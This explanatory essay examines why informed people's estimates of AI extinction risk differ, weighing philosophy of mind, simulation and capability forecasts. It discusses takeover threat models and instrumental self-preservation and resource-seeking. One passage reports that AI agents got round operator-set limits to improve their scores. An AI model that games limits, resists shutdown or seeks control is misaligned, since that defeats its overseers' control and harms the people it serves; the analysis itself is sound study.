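# Why people disagree about AI risk: beliefs about mind and simulation versus estimates of capability

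## What is disputed, and what counts as a source of disagreement

In debates about AI, an existential catastrophe means human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery. A risk estimate, informally called p(doom) for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI causes such a catastrophe by a given date. Informed people give estimates ranging from zero to above 99%. They may differ because of what they believe about minds and reality, what they expect AI systems to be able to do, or what they expect to happen once the systems can do it.

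### The published figures

The most extreme estimates of AI risk are some years old. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen at 0% and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, below 0.01%. It lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), above 95% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It gives no time frame for any of the four estimates.

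Newer statements about extinction risk more often give a time frame. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. A month later, Nate Soares of MIRI said he thought it more likely than not that humanity does not have a decade left, according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, gave a 10–20% chance of extinction within thirty years in December 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

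In surveys, median estimates of the risk are low, but individual answers vary widely. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority of high answers pulled the mean up to 14.4%. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75% (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*), and the highest group median was 4.75%. If members of one profession disagree about as much as the whole field does, profession alone cannot explain much of the disagreement.

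These numbers don't directly show who is most worried, because Hinton's figure covers thirty years and Hubinger's covers ten. Spread evenly over time, Hinton's 10–20% comes to roughly 3–7% for the first decade, which would make him less worried than Hubinger. But a person who thinks most of the danger falls in the next few years could hold both figures at once. Hinton has also given two numbers for what sounds like one question. In 2024 he put his own impression above 50%, then lowered it to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions.

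Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the board of its nonprofit in September 2026, has given several probabilities that differ without being inconsistent, because they cover different events, periods and conditions. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over three years at 15%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). In November he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year, meaning that AI systems decide what happens on Earth in place of humans, at about 10%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The same month he gave "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome, that within a year misaligned AI stops people living normally because they are dead, enslaved or caught in the collateral damage. He also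 called takeover "something like a coin flip" if developers build as fast as they can. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, opens by treating the coin flip as the odds for the next year or so, although the sentence he then quotes includes a condition and gives no date. Shendruk makes a similar mistake with Hubinger, changing his "next decade" to "by 2030".

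A risk estimate needs an event, a deadline and a statement of what it assumes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, traces the first two requirements to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that many experts forecast too vaguely to be held to account. Some estimates of different events can still be compared, because AI can't be more likely to cause extinction by one date than to kill a tenth of humanity by a later one. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast a less than 5% chance that AI kills around a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gives a higher figure for extinction over a shorter period. Differences in definition can't explain that disagreement, or the one between LeCun and Yudkowsky.

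Shendruk would say that none of this matters because the figures are hunches, with no measurements behind them and no past extinctions caused by AI from which to compute a rate. Hinton partly agrees, and told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The objection is a good reason to ignore the difference between 10% and 15%, but two hunches that differ by a factor of a thousand still need explaining. Some people well placed to judge don't have a settled hunch. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

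### Three candidate explanations

A single percentage conceals the reasoning behind it. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break it into four probabilities. The chance that transformative AI arrives within some period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people, is p₁. The chance that such AI then takes over the important decisions is p₂. The chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing is p₃, and p₄ is the chance that an AI with good goals at the start resists correction when they later go wrong. Two routes lead to disaster, so

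p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are one half, the overall probability of disaster is 19%. If arrival is certain and the other three are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 20%. Two people can therefore reach nearly the same total while disagreeing about most of the probabilities behind it. For a LeCun-like figure of 0.01%, Growiec and Prettner use an even chance of arrival and 1% for each later step, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance of arrival with certain disaster afterwards gives the same result. These values are illustrative, and Growiec and Prettner knew of no study that had asked experts to estimate the actual ones.

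One explanation of the gap is that people hold different beliefs about what minds or reality are, which ordinary evidence about AI systems does not settle. Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* argues that nobody has seen a superintelligence or a machine that most people agree is conscious, so the evidence is inconclusive and people rely on philosophy, political instinct or group loyalty. Applied to risk, the argument is that a dangerous machine must want something and that wanting requires a mind, so people who deny that machines have minds can keep their estimate of the risk near zero whatever the latest system does. Growiec and Prettner reject the premise, arguing that a takeover requires neither consciousness nor hostility, only a conflict of objectives over something scarce, such as energy. Only two of the Institute's five disagreements,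 on machine consciousness and on whether language models can produce new explanations, concern what minds are or can do. The others are about governance, alignment and jobs.

A less philosophical explanation is that people differ in their capability estimates, which are forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do and when. The arrival dates for transformative AI that Growiec and Prettner collect range from 2027 to 2047. Someone who expects no such system this century doesn't need a view about its motives. But how much these differences matter depends on the period a risk estimate covers. A twenty-year difference in arrival dates matters a great deal to an estimate for 2035 and far less to one for 2100, when all of those dates will have passed.

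People may also agree about what the machines will be able to do but disagree about what follows. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment (better means of making its goals compatible with human ones), he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently. Harry Law of the Cosmos Institute expects current methods to achieve much of that alignment already, because a model that learns to predict human writing has to absorb what humans praise and condemn, and later training selects among dispositions that human norms have already shaped. Both men could accept the same arrival date, since their disagreement is about p₂, p₃ and p₄.

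### Physicalism, functionalism and two meanings of "simulation"

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Masley argues in *Ideas from philosophy I use to think about AI* that if the brain is a physical machine, then a machine that can do everything a brain can do is possible in principle. This does not imply that one will be built soon, and he allows that it might take thousands of years. He reports that 52% of professional philosophers, and 60% of philosophers of mind, accept physicalism or lean towards it.

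Functionalism is the further claim that a mental state such as pain is defined by its causes and its effects on the rest of the system, whatever the system is made of. Masley gives the example of a doll that says "ouch" when someone presses a button. The doll shows an outward sign of pain but lacks the inner organisation that functionalism requires. Computational functionalism is the stronger claim that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever the hardware.

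A physicalist can reject both. According to the mind-brain identity theory, pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres, which would rule out pain in a computer without any appeal to souls. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to the way a living body keeps itself going, which is also compatible with physicalism. Masley thinks physicalism nevertheless makes functionalism likely. He imagines replacing one neuron with a chip that sends the same signals at the same times. The person's behaviour would stay the same, including their reports of their experience, so he infers that the experience would stay the same too. The replacement could then be repeated until most of the brain is silicon. Opponents will challenge the inference from unchanged reports to unchanged experience. Even if the argument works, it concerns chips that replace neurons one by one, which is a different case from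 a program on an ordinary computer.

The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation run by some other civilisation or system. Its most familiar source is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also wrote one of the best-known books on AI risk. "Simulation" also has a second, unrelated meaning. When people say that a program merely simulates thought, they mean that it produces the outputs of thinking without thinking.

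The two meanings of "simulation" are easy to confuse because they are related. If our whole world, including our brains, were a program, then a program would be producing real experience. Someone who believes that programs can only mimic thought therefore has a reason to reject this form of the simulation hypothesis. But someone can also reject it and still believe that programs could think. A system that only simulates planning could still be dangerous, because the plan it produces may work.

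### Three senses of "source"

Calling a belief the source of a disagreement can mean that the belief correlates with risk estimates across people, that settling the question would shrink the gap in estimates, or that people cite the belief as their reason. An invented case shows that one of these claims can be true without another.

Suppose a hundred people attend a workshop, including Ada, who estimates the risk from AI at 40%, and Ben, who estimates it at 2%. Attendees who think a computer could be conscious tend to give higher estimates, because they picked up both opinions from the same books, but neither Ada nor Ben would change their estimate if the question of consciousness were settled. Ben says his estimate is low because machines have no drive to survive. If he were convinced that they do, he would move only to 3%, because he thinks they will be too weak for it to matter. If both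 assume that by 2030 an AI system can run a year-long engineering project alone, Ada's estimate rises to 45% and Ben's to 30%. If they assume that it cannot, their estimates fall to 12% and 1%. Either assumption cuts the gap between them from 38 points to 15 or less. Neither had mentioned this question, because each took the answer for granted. Answers to it also don't predict estimates across the whole group, since many who expect such systems also expect people to stay in control of them.

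In that room, three things are sources of the disagreement in different senses. The belief about consciousness correlates with the disagreement, the missing survival drive is the reason people cite for it, and settling the question about the engineering project would bring the two sides into agreement.

Each sense of "source of disagreement" calls for a different method. Surveys measure whether two opinions are correlated, but they are poor at showing why; the Cosmos Institute suspects an "underlying temperament" behind many of the pairings it notices. Conditional forecasts, in which people state what their risk estimate would be if a question were settled one way or the other, measure how far the gap between their estimates would shrink. They depend on people knowing how they would react to news they have not had. They are also better suited to questions that events can answer. No event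 within the forecast period will establish whether a computer could be conscious, so a study built on such forecasts may find foundational beliefs unimportant because it left them out. Analysis of arguments, in essays or transcripts, measures the reasons people give. It misses whatever a writer thinks too obvious to state, and it cannot distinguish reasons that led to a conclusion from reasons found later to defend it.

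A foundational belief can also affect a risk estimate by changing a capability estimate, in which case both explanations describe parts of the same causal process. According to the Cosmos Institute, the physicist David Deutsch holds that knowledge grows by bold conjecture and criticism, and that a language model can only interpolate within what people have already written. This view of what thinking is would affect a risk estimate through p₁, because a machine that cannot form new explanations will not take over scientific research. The Institute also says that functionalists tend to be optimistic about discovery by language models, and that people who tie minds to biology tend to doubt that larger models will keep improving. It offers no data for either pattern. The second also depends on an extra premise, that ability requires whatever living things have and computers lack, which does not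 follow from Seth's claim about consciousness.

If the chain holds for some people, a survey that compared only those with equal capability estimates would find that their beliefs about mind made little difference, because it would miss how those beliefs had already influenced the capability estimates. Evidence could also change such people's risk estimates indirectly. If a language model were shown to have produced a new scientific explanation, that would not settle whether machines can be conscious, but it would remove Deutsch's reason for a low p₁, and a risk estimate based on that reason should rise.

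## The view that danger depends on whether a machine can have a mind

Some people keep their risk estimates near zero because they deny that machines have minds. Spelled out, their argument is:

1. An AI system is dangerous in its own right, as opposed to dangerous in somebody's hands, only if it has goals or understanding of its own.
2. Only a mind can have goals or understanding.
3. Running a program does not produce a mind.
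4. So any danger from computers comes from the people who build and use them.

A person who accepts this argument can also accept the boldest forecasts of AI capability. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, p₃ and p₄ both concern the AI's goals. If machines cannot have goals, both are zero, and so is the total, even if transformative AI arrives next year. The formula does not cover deliberate misuse, and the argument does not rule it out. If the premises hold, a belief about minds could therefore produce an estimate of zero on its own.

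### Searle and the Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle made this argument in his October 2014 review, in The New York Review of Books, of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far more capable than people might come to threaten humanity. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes the central passages. Searle wrote that such machines would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", because their designers merely make them behave as if they had a psychology. He could easily imagine someone programming robots to kill every human they recognise, but he held that the motive would then be the programmer's. Levine's *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* summarises his view as being that computers endanger us only as fire and nuclear reactions do, when people misuse them.

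Searle supports the claim that programs don't produce minds with a thought experiment from 1980, the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. People outside post questions through a slot, and his answers are so good that they take him for a native speaker, though he has no idea what any of it means. A computer running the same rules does nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it understands nothing either. Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still not understand Chinese.

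Searle is a physicalist who rejects computational functionalism. Course notes from MIT quote his view that only machines can think, namely brains and anything else with the same causal powers. His reassurance therefore covers computers but not every machine people might build, since on his account an artificial brain with the right causal powers could hate us.

### Bishop, Rao and Deutsch

Three other writers connect danger with mind, but none reaches quite the same conclusion as Searle. Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, comes closest. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* (2015), he relies on the Chinese Room, Roger Penrose's argument that mathematical insight cannot be computed, and his own argument, called Dancing with Pixies.

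Suppose a robot feels something because of the program it runs. Over a short period, with its inputs fixed, the program passes through a series of internal states, say A, B and C. A cup of tea also passes through a series of physical states in that time, no two of them alike. If we label those states A, B and C, then under those labels the tea has run the program. If running the program is enough for feeling, the tea feels what the robot feels, and so does every other object in the universe. Bishop finds this absurd and therefore rejects the assumption that a robot can feel something because of the program it runs.

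Critics such as David Chalmers reply that a program also determines what the machine would have done with different inputs, and that nothing in the tea corresponds to this. A defender of Bishop can ask why inputs the robot never received should affect what it felt. Philosophers haven't settled the question.

Bishop infers that any apparent goal in a robot only reflects "a deep rooted longing in its designer". Yet he calls AI an existential threat because of what he calls artificial stupidity. In his light-hearted example, two pricing programs, each reacting to the other, drove the price of a biology book on Amazon up to $23,698,655.93 in April 2011. He fears the same kind of escalation between armed robots, for instance on the Korean border, where South Korea had installed robots with machine guns and North Korea has nuclear weapons.

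Neither bookseller wanted a price of $23 million, and the programs that set it had no desires. MIRI gives a more expensive example from 2012, when faulty trading software lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes. Keeping computers away from bad people would not have prevented such harm, so attributing it to the people who wrote the code is much less reassuring than Searle's argument.

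Bishop does dismiss the risk of a takeover by machines that outthink us, because he expects a person working with an AI system always to be more powerful than the system alone. He derives this capability estimate from his beliefs about mind, but events can prove it wrong even if nobody settles which things have conscious experience.

Venkatesh Rao, who writes essays about technology, criticises people who fear superintelligence for assuming, without saying so, that there is something it is like to be a superintelligence. Philosophers often define consciousness this way, and there is presumably something it is like to be a bat but not a brick. Rao thinks a machine could acquire such an inner life only by living in a world and learning from it, through a body or something like one. He thinks ordinary engineering can manage the risks from a machine of that kind, and he compares living alongside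 it to living alongside sharks or the virus that causes Covid-19. The virus is an awkward example for his argument, because it has no inner life and has killed millions of people.

Rao's second argument is more important to his case. He thinks that extra computing power brings steeply diminishing gains in real-world effectiveness, so a machine with a hundred times our computing power would be far less than a hundred times as capable, and that humans may already be near the limit. His critics answer that a program can copy itself and cooperate perfectly with its copies, which no human conspirator can do. This part of the dispute is about capability, and both sides could argue it without mentioning experience.

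David Deutsch, unlike Searle, thinks the right program would be a mind, but that nobody will write it until someone understands how people create new explanations. He calls people "universal explainers" and believes a machine with the same ability would be a person in the full moral sense. Those who apply his view to AI risk conclude that a true general intelligence would be a colleague, and that locking it up would be the surest way to make it an enemy.

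People can be dangerous, so the argument also needs the premise that moral knowledge grows along with other knowledge. If it does, a mind that surpassed us in physics would also understand better than we do why killing is wrong. Bostrom disagrees. Under his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a mind could understand exactly why people condemn murder and still not care. Intelligent people have both supported and opposed most atrocities, so human history doesn't settle the question.

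Deutsch's followers also object to forecasting itself. They draw on Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict a future discovery, because predicting it in detail would mean making it now, and so they regard dates for general AI as prophecy. But the argument only rules out describing the content of a discovery in advance. Engineers in the 1960s correctly forecast that chips would become far denser, without knowing most of the techniques that would make this possible.

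### Competence without consciousness

The standard reply to Searle is that he has answered a claim Bostrom never made. In a passage that MIRI quotes, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the concern is "the ability to make high-quality decisions", not "spooky emergent consciousness". By a high-quality decision he means one that scores well on an objective, which human designers presumably supply. One problem is that the objective may leave out something people care about, because human values are hard to write down. Another is that a capable system will tend to keep itself running and acquire resources, since it can't finish its task otherwise.

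Russell also describes the mechanism mathematically. When a system adjusts n variables but its objective depends on only k < n of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and one of those may matter to us. Suppose a planning system runs a factory with the sole objective of maximizing output. Each extra litre of river water raises output slightly, and nothing in the objective limits water use, so the system draws every litre it can get. The river dries up even though the system has no feelings about it.

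Steven Pinker has objected that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the human urge to dominate came only from natural selection. MIRI accepts the distinction but says it doesn't remove the danger. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It has no urge to dominate, but it could calculate more digits if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. Machines with very different final goals can therefore have reason to take the same intermediate steps.

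Bostrom also calls his definition of superintelligence "noncommittal regarding qualia", the felt qualities of experience, and says in a footnote that he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have true intentionality, meaning thoughts that are really about something. According to MIRI, Searle mentions neither passage.

Chalmers took the same approach in his 2010 paper on the singularity, which a commenter quotes in Forumite's *Searle vs Bostrom* (2022). He believes that a system that copied our internal computational structure would also have a mind, so he could have argued against Searle directly. Instead, he stipulates that intelligence means behaviour, measured by a system's physical outputs. He argues that machines whose outputs look superintelligent will transform the world whether or not they are conscious.

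Searle anticipated this reply. He grants that behaviour is enough for many purposes, and asks of a computer that flies planes or wins at chess, "who cares if it is totally nonconscious?" But he says that worrying about a maliciously motivated machine makes sense only if the malice is real. His concession weakens this argument, because a computer that can fly a plane without being conscious can also crash one. Malice would require a mind, but the danger in Russell's factory example does not depend on malice.

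Searle used the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. In his view, it did not literally play chess, because it did not know that it was playing. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board, whom Deep Blue's knight is about to crush. That person has reason to care how good Deep Blue's moves are, but not whether they count as playing.

### What "goal" means

The word "goal" can mean a felt desire, such as wanting a drink, or an outcome that a system reliably brings about, changing its methods when something gets in the way. MIRI uses the word in this second, behavioural sense for Deep Blue, as shorthand for the winning positions that Deep Blue steers the board towards.

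Searle's argument has two premises, that only a mind can have goals and that a machine is dangerous only if it has goals. No single meaning of "goal" makes both true. If a goal is a felt desire, it is plausible that only a mind can have one, but there is no good reason to think that a machine needs goals to be dangerous, because the factory system drains the river without desiring anything. If a goal is a pattern of behaviour, danger plausibly does depend on goals, since a machine that doesn't steer towards anything in particular is unlikely to take over anything. But goals in this sense don't require a mind, because Deep Blue had a goal without having a mind. "Understanding" is ambiguous in the same way, since it can mean either a felt grasp of something or the ability to use information about it.

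The premise that computation produces no mind matters least to an estimate of AI risk, although philosophers have debated it the longest. Someone can fully accept the Chinese Room argument and still estimate that the risk is high.

Someone could defend this view by claiming that nothing without consciousness could ever be competent enough to be dangerous. MIRI admits that nobody can rule this out, since nobody knows what consciousness does for people. But Searle cannot easily make this claim, because his thought experiment begins with a program that converses perfectly and understands nothing. If perfect conversation is possible without a mind, it is hard to see why perfect planning would require one.

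The behavioural meaning of "goal" is also a problem for people who argue that AI is dangerous, because even a thermostat has a goal in this sense, and a thermostat doesn't resist being unplugged. A dangerous machine would have to pursue an outcome in many different situations, plan far ahead and treat interference as an obstacle. Bostrom predicts that capable systems will do this, but calling an outcome a goal doesn't show that they will. A sceptic can leave minds out of the argument and say that real systems will be too erratic or too easily corrected to behave that way. This is a better objection than Searle's, and evidence can count for or against it.

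The conduct of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 is evidence against the claim that the danger comes only from users. An agent is a language model that works through a long task with software tools. When a step fails, it reads the error message and tries something else, so it has a goal in the behavioural sense, at least until the task ends. When an agent gets round a limit set by its operators to get a better score, it does something that its users did not intend, and one can explain its behaviour without deciding whether it felt anything.

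Such an episode doesn't show that the agent desired the score or had a lasting aim. The agent's own account of its motives is poor evidence of desire, because it learned to write from people, who do have desires. It may also have picked up only a narrow habit in training. To learn whether it protects itself or gathers resources in general, researchers have to vary the task, the instructions and whether anyone is watching. The results should influence Bishop and Rao, whose positions include claims about what machines can do, but such results can't settle the question for Searle, who designed the Chinese Room so that no behaviour would count as evidence of a mind.

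### Whether a successor counts as a survivor

Beliefs about mind can also affect a risk estimate by changing which futures count as a catastrophe. Existential risks are risks to "us", but writers on the subject rarely say who we are, as Sauchelli points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*. Bostrom's definition refers to the extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI system that outlived everyone might qualify. Toby Ord says outright in *The Precipice* that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we bring into being.

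Philosophers give two main answers to what a person is. According to animalism, each of us is a living human organism. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self, which lasts as long as enough of its memories, plans and character carry over. The psychological approach draws support from an imagined brain transplant. If your brain went into another body and your memories went with it, most people would say that you had moved, although your original organism stayed behind.

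Sauchelli works out what each answer implies for AI. On animalism, no silicon machine can be one of us, so if only machines remain, we have died out. The implications of the psychological approach depend on the theory of mind paired with it. If consciousness needs living tissue, a digital successor is still not one of us. If functionalism is true, a machine with the right memories, plans and experience could be one of us, and a future with only such machines need not mean that we are extinct. He imagines such machines trying and failing to save biological humans from an environmental disaster, which would be a terrible loss even though some of us would have survived.

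Sauchelli also describes people who can survive only by replacing everything except their upper brains or nervous systems with artificial parts. An animalist has to call that extinction, even if these people carry on with their lives. He suspects that most writers on existential risk would disagree, and he thinks they should therefore stop describing the threat as one to *Homo sapiens*.

People who expect the same events can report different risks because they disagree about what counts as human survival. Suppose two people both see a 20% chance that machines will have replaced biological humans by 2100. One counts half of those futures as survival in another form and reports a risk of 10%, while the other counts none of them and reports 20%. Views about survival can also raise an estimate. An animalist would count it as the end of humanity if the whole population voluntarily uploaded, copying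 their minds to computers and giving up their bodies.

The effect is probably small for most people. To lower an estimate from 20% to 0.01% this way, someone would have to count 1,999 out of every 2,000 such futures as survival, but the takeovers people usually fear involve machines that don't carry on anyone's memories or plans. Sauchelli makes no claim about how likely any of these futures is. He doubts that today's AI systems count as some of us, because he isn't yet convinced that our kind of consciousness is possible in digital form.

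### Machines as possible victims

MIRI compares asking whether a machine is conscious to asking whether bears are conscious. The answer would hardly change the advice to hikers, but it would change how we ought to treat bears. Similarly, learning that an AI system was conscious might not change its likely effect on humans, but it might mean that its welfare counts too. Sauchelli adds that a machine could deserve moral consideration without being one of us, as many animals do.

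The philosopher Leonard Dung has argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and he has written separately about how to deal with the risk that AI systems suffer. The second risk does not depend on the first. Suppose people stay safely in charge of a vast number of miserable programs. Searle would see nothing wrong, because in his view the programs would not be suffering. For someone who thinks that programs can feel, this may be among the worst possible outcomes, but a survey about extinction would not record it.

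Beliefs about an AI system's moral status also affect which precautions people will accept. Confining the system, altering its goals and switching it off are ordinary precautions if it is a tool, but they look like imprisonment or worse if it is a person, as Deutsch says a true general intelligence would be. Someone who sees them that way may accept a higher risk to avoid them. Two people who agree on the probability of catastrophe can therefore disagree about what to do.

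### The claim that metaphysics shapes every forecast

An essay in the magazine Phi/AI, reposted on the forum LessWrong, makes the more ambitious claim that beliefs about reality influence all predictions about AI, including those of people who never think about philosophy. It argues that intelligence correlates with consciousness and that views about consciousness are a matter of metaphysical belief, so metaphysical belief influences every prediction about intelligence.

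The inference is weak because capability and consciousness can go together in animals without a forecast of capability depending on a theory of consciousness. The essay notes that doctors can switch consciousness off with an anaesthetic although nobody knows how it arises, and people have forecast the strength of chess programs without any view on whether the programs enjoy winning.

The essay's evidence consists of poll results and imagined cases. According to the figures it cites, 67% of the public and the same share of experts think AI could become conscious, and 81% of Americans believe in something spiritual beyond the natural world. These figures show that people disagree about metaphysics, but they don't link a person's metaphysical views to that person's forecast about AI.

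Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. The essay's author says this makes sense in a lifeless physical universe, then imagines three other kinds of universe. In one, a God who answers prayers might step in, and in another, the supervisors of a simulation might. In the third, the universe is conscious and steers living things towards survival. Each offers some chance of rescue, so anyone who takes these possibilities seriously should lower their estimate of the risk.

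A commenter replied that the direction of the adjustment is unclear, because many traditions describe higher powers that destroy or nearly destroy humanity, twice in the Bible alone. The author conceded that he had left out the assumption that no alternative to physicalism is more dangerous than physicalism, but he still thought this was true of the most plausible alternatives. The commenter also pointed out that Chalmers, whom the essay cites against easy physicalism, signed the 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

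Even if the argument's assumptions are correct, the adjustment is modest. An overall risk estimate is the average of the estimates for each possible universe, weighted by how likely each universe is. Suppose someone gives physicalism a 60% probability, with a 20% risk if it is true, and gives the other 40% to a universe whose guardian would certainly prevent the disaster. Their overall estimate is 12%. To lower a 95% estimate to 1%, they would have to be about 99% sure of the guardian. Some religious believers are that sure, and the thesis may be true for them, but it is much less plausible as an explanation of why AI researchers disagree.

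For *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two large databases of academic literature in September 2024 and found 233 records on existential risk from AI. They kept 81 after removing duplicates and off-topic papers, and at least two of the three read each paper, using a common coding sheet. They report that a considerable proportion of the papers define uncontrollable AI by consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality, and another dates the start of a new period from when machines become self-conscious. Bareis and colleagues conclude that such authors tacitly hold a functionalist theory of mind, according to which consciousness will simply appear as algorithms improve.

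Some academics, then, do argue that AI will be dangerous because it will be sentient, and Searle and Rao can fairly object that sentience may never come. That objection doesn't affect Russell's and Bostrom's arguments. The corpus may misrepresent the debate because, as the reviewers acknowledge, most of it has taken place in books and blogs that the databases don't cover.

The review has weaknesses as evidence about why forecasts differ. Bareis and colleagues say that "a considerable proportion" of the 81 papers make the assumption, but never say how many. The functionalism is their interpretation of what the papers leave unsaid. They also note, with some disapproval, that many papers define AI by what it can do, but accepting such a definition doesn't require a theory of experience. Dung's list of what a dangerous system would need includes planning, persuasion, hacking and scientific ability,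 and someone can believe a program has these abilities without believing it can feel.

Most importantly, they did not test whether any author's forecast would change without the assumption about consciousness. An argument that AI will rebel once it learns that it can die presumably depends on that assumption. Dung's argument does not depend on it, and his forecast is among the most pessimistic they discuss.

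## Beliefs about physical reality and the simulation hypothesis

Searle thought that a computer could behave exactly like a person without having a mind. Other sceptics make the more easily checked claim that no computer will ever do what a brain does, because no program can reproduce certain physical processes. Someone who believes this can have a low risk estimate without holding any view about consciousness.

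### Two arguments that brains are beyond computers

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". Because F is consistent, it can't prove G, so G is true.

In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no computer program can reproduce all of a mathematician's reasoning. Suppose one did. Everything the program can prove belongs to some formal system F, so there is a sentence G that it cannot prove. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so the program has missed some of the mathematician's reasoning. Lucas could repeat the argument against any replacement program. Roger Penrose reasoned that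 if mathematical insight isn't computable, some physical process in the brain isn't either, since brains are physical. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff looked for this process in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside nerve cells, where they think quantum states collapse in a way that no algorithm can reproduce.

The usual reply, which Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that the mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and the program can prove the same thing. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and here F is a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning. People are poor judges of consistency. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, spent years building arithmetic on axioms from which Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that he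 means the beliefs they would hold after correction. But this describes an ideal mathematician, and it is no longer clear that any actual brain does what the argument says a computer can't. Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it.

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. A complex system in their sense exchanges energy with its surroundings, changes its own elements and rules, and behaves differently in different contexts. Its past is also a poor sample of its future, which is a problem for machine learning because it fits a model to past data and relies on new cases being similar. They think societies are complex systems too, so a machine trying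 to rule one could not calculate how people would respond.

One difficulty is that predicting a system is harder than building something that works like it. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day a month ahead, but climate models still produce realistic storms and dry spells. Similarly, a simulated brain might soon diverge from the person it was based on and still behave like a person. A machine also doesn't have to work the way a brain does to match its results, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Ruling a society doesn't require a mathematical model of it either, since no conqueror has ever had one and several have ruled successfully using rough guesses.

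### The thesis that a computer can simulate any physical system

David Deutsch takes the opposite view. In 1985 he proposed that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so some program would do everything it does. His proposal goes further than the Church–Turing thesis of the 1930s, which is that a machine of the kind Alan Turing described can compute whatever a person could work out by following rules with pencil and paper.

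Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about physics, and it is false if Penrose is right about quantum collapse. It also conflicts with classical physics, in which quantities vary continuously while a computer moves in discrete steps, so Deutsch framed it in terms of quantum physics and quantum computers. The principle sets no limit on the time or data a simulation would need. A simulation might take longer than the age of the universe, or need more detail about a living brain than any scanner could collect.

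These beliefs affect a risk estimate by adding or removing a ceiling on AI capability. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, a low ceiling means a low p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives. Someone who is 90% sure that such a ceiling exists, and would put the risk at 30% if it didn't, ends up with an estimate of 3%. To reach LeCun's 0.01% this way, they would have to be about 99.97% sure, which is a lot of confidence to place in a disputed argument about Gödel or complexity.

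To reduce AI risk, a limit on what computers can do also has to rule out dangerous skills. Lucas's argument, even if sound, would leave most of those skills within a computer's reach, since breaking into a bank's network, for example, doesn't require recognising the truth of a Gödel sentence. Penrose tries to close this gap by extending the argument to understanding in general, but Gödel's theorem doesn't support the extension.

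Unlike Searle's position, a claim that machines can't exceed some level of ability would be refuted by a machine that did. Landgrebe and Smith devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen asked people to hold five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine and say which was the human. Participants chose the language model GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a persona, 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that five minutes of chat isn't mastery, but their argument becomes less reassuring each time they have to raise the standard. A machine that falls short doesn't prove them right, because a later one may succeed.

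### Bostrom's trilemma

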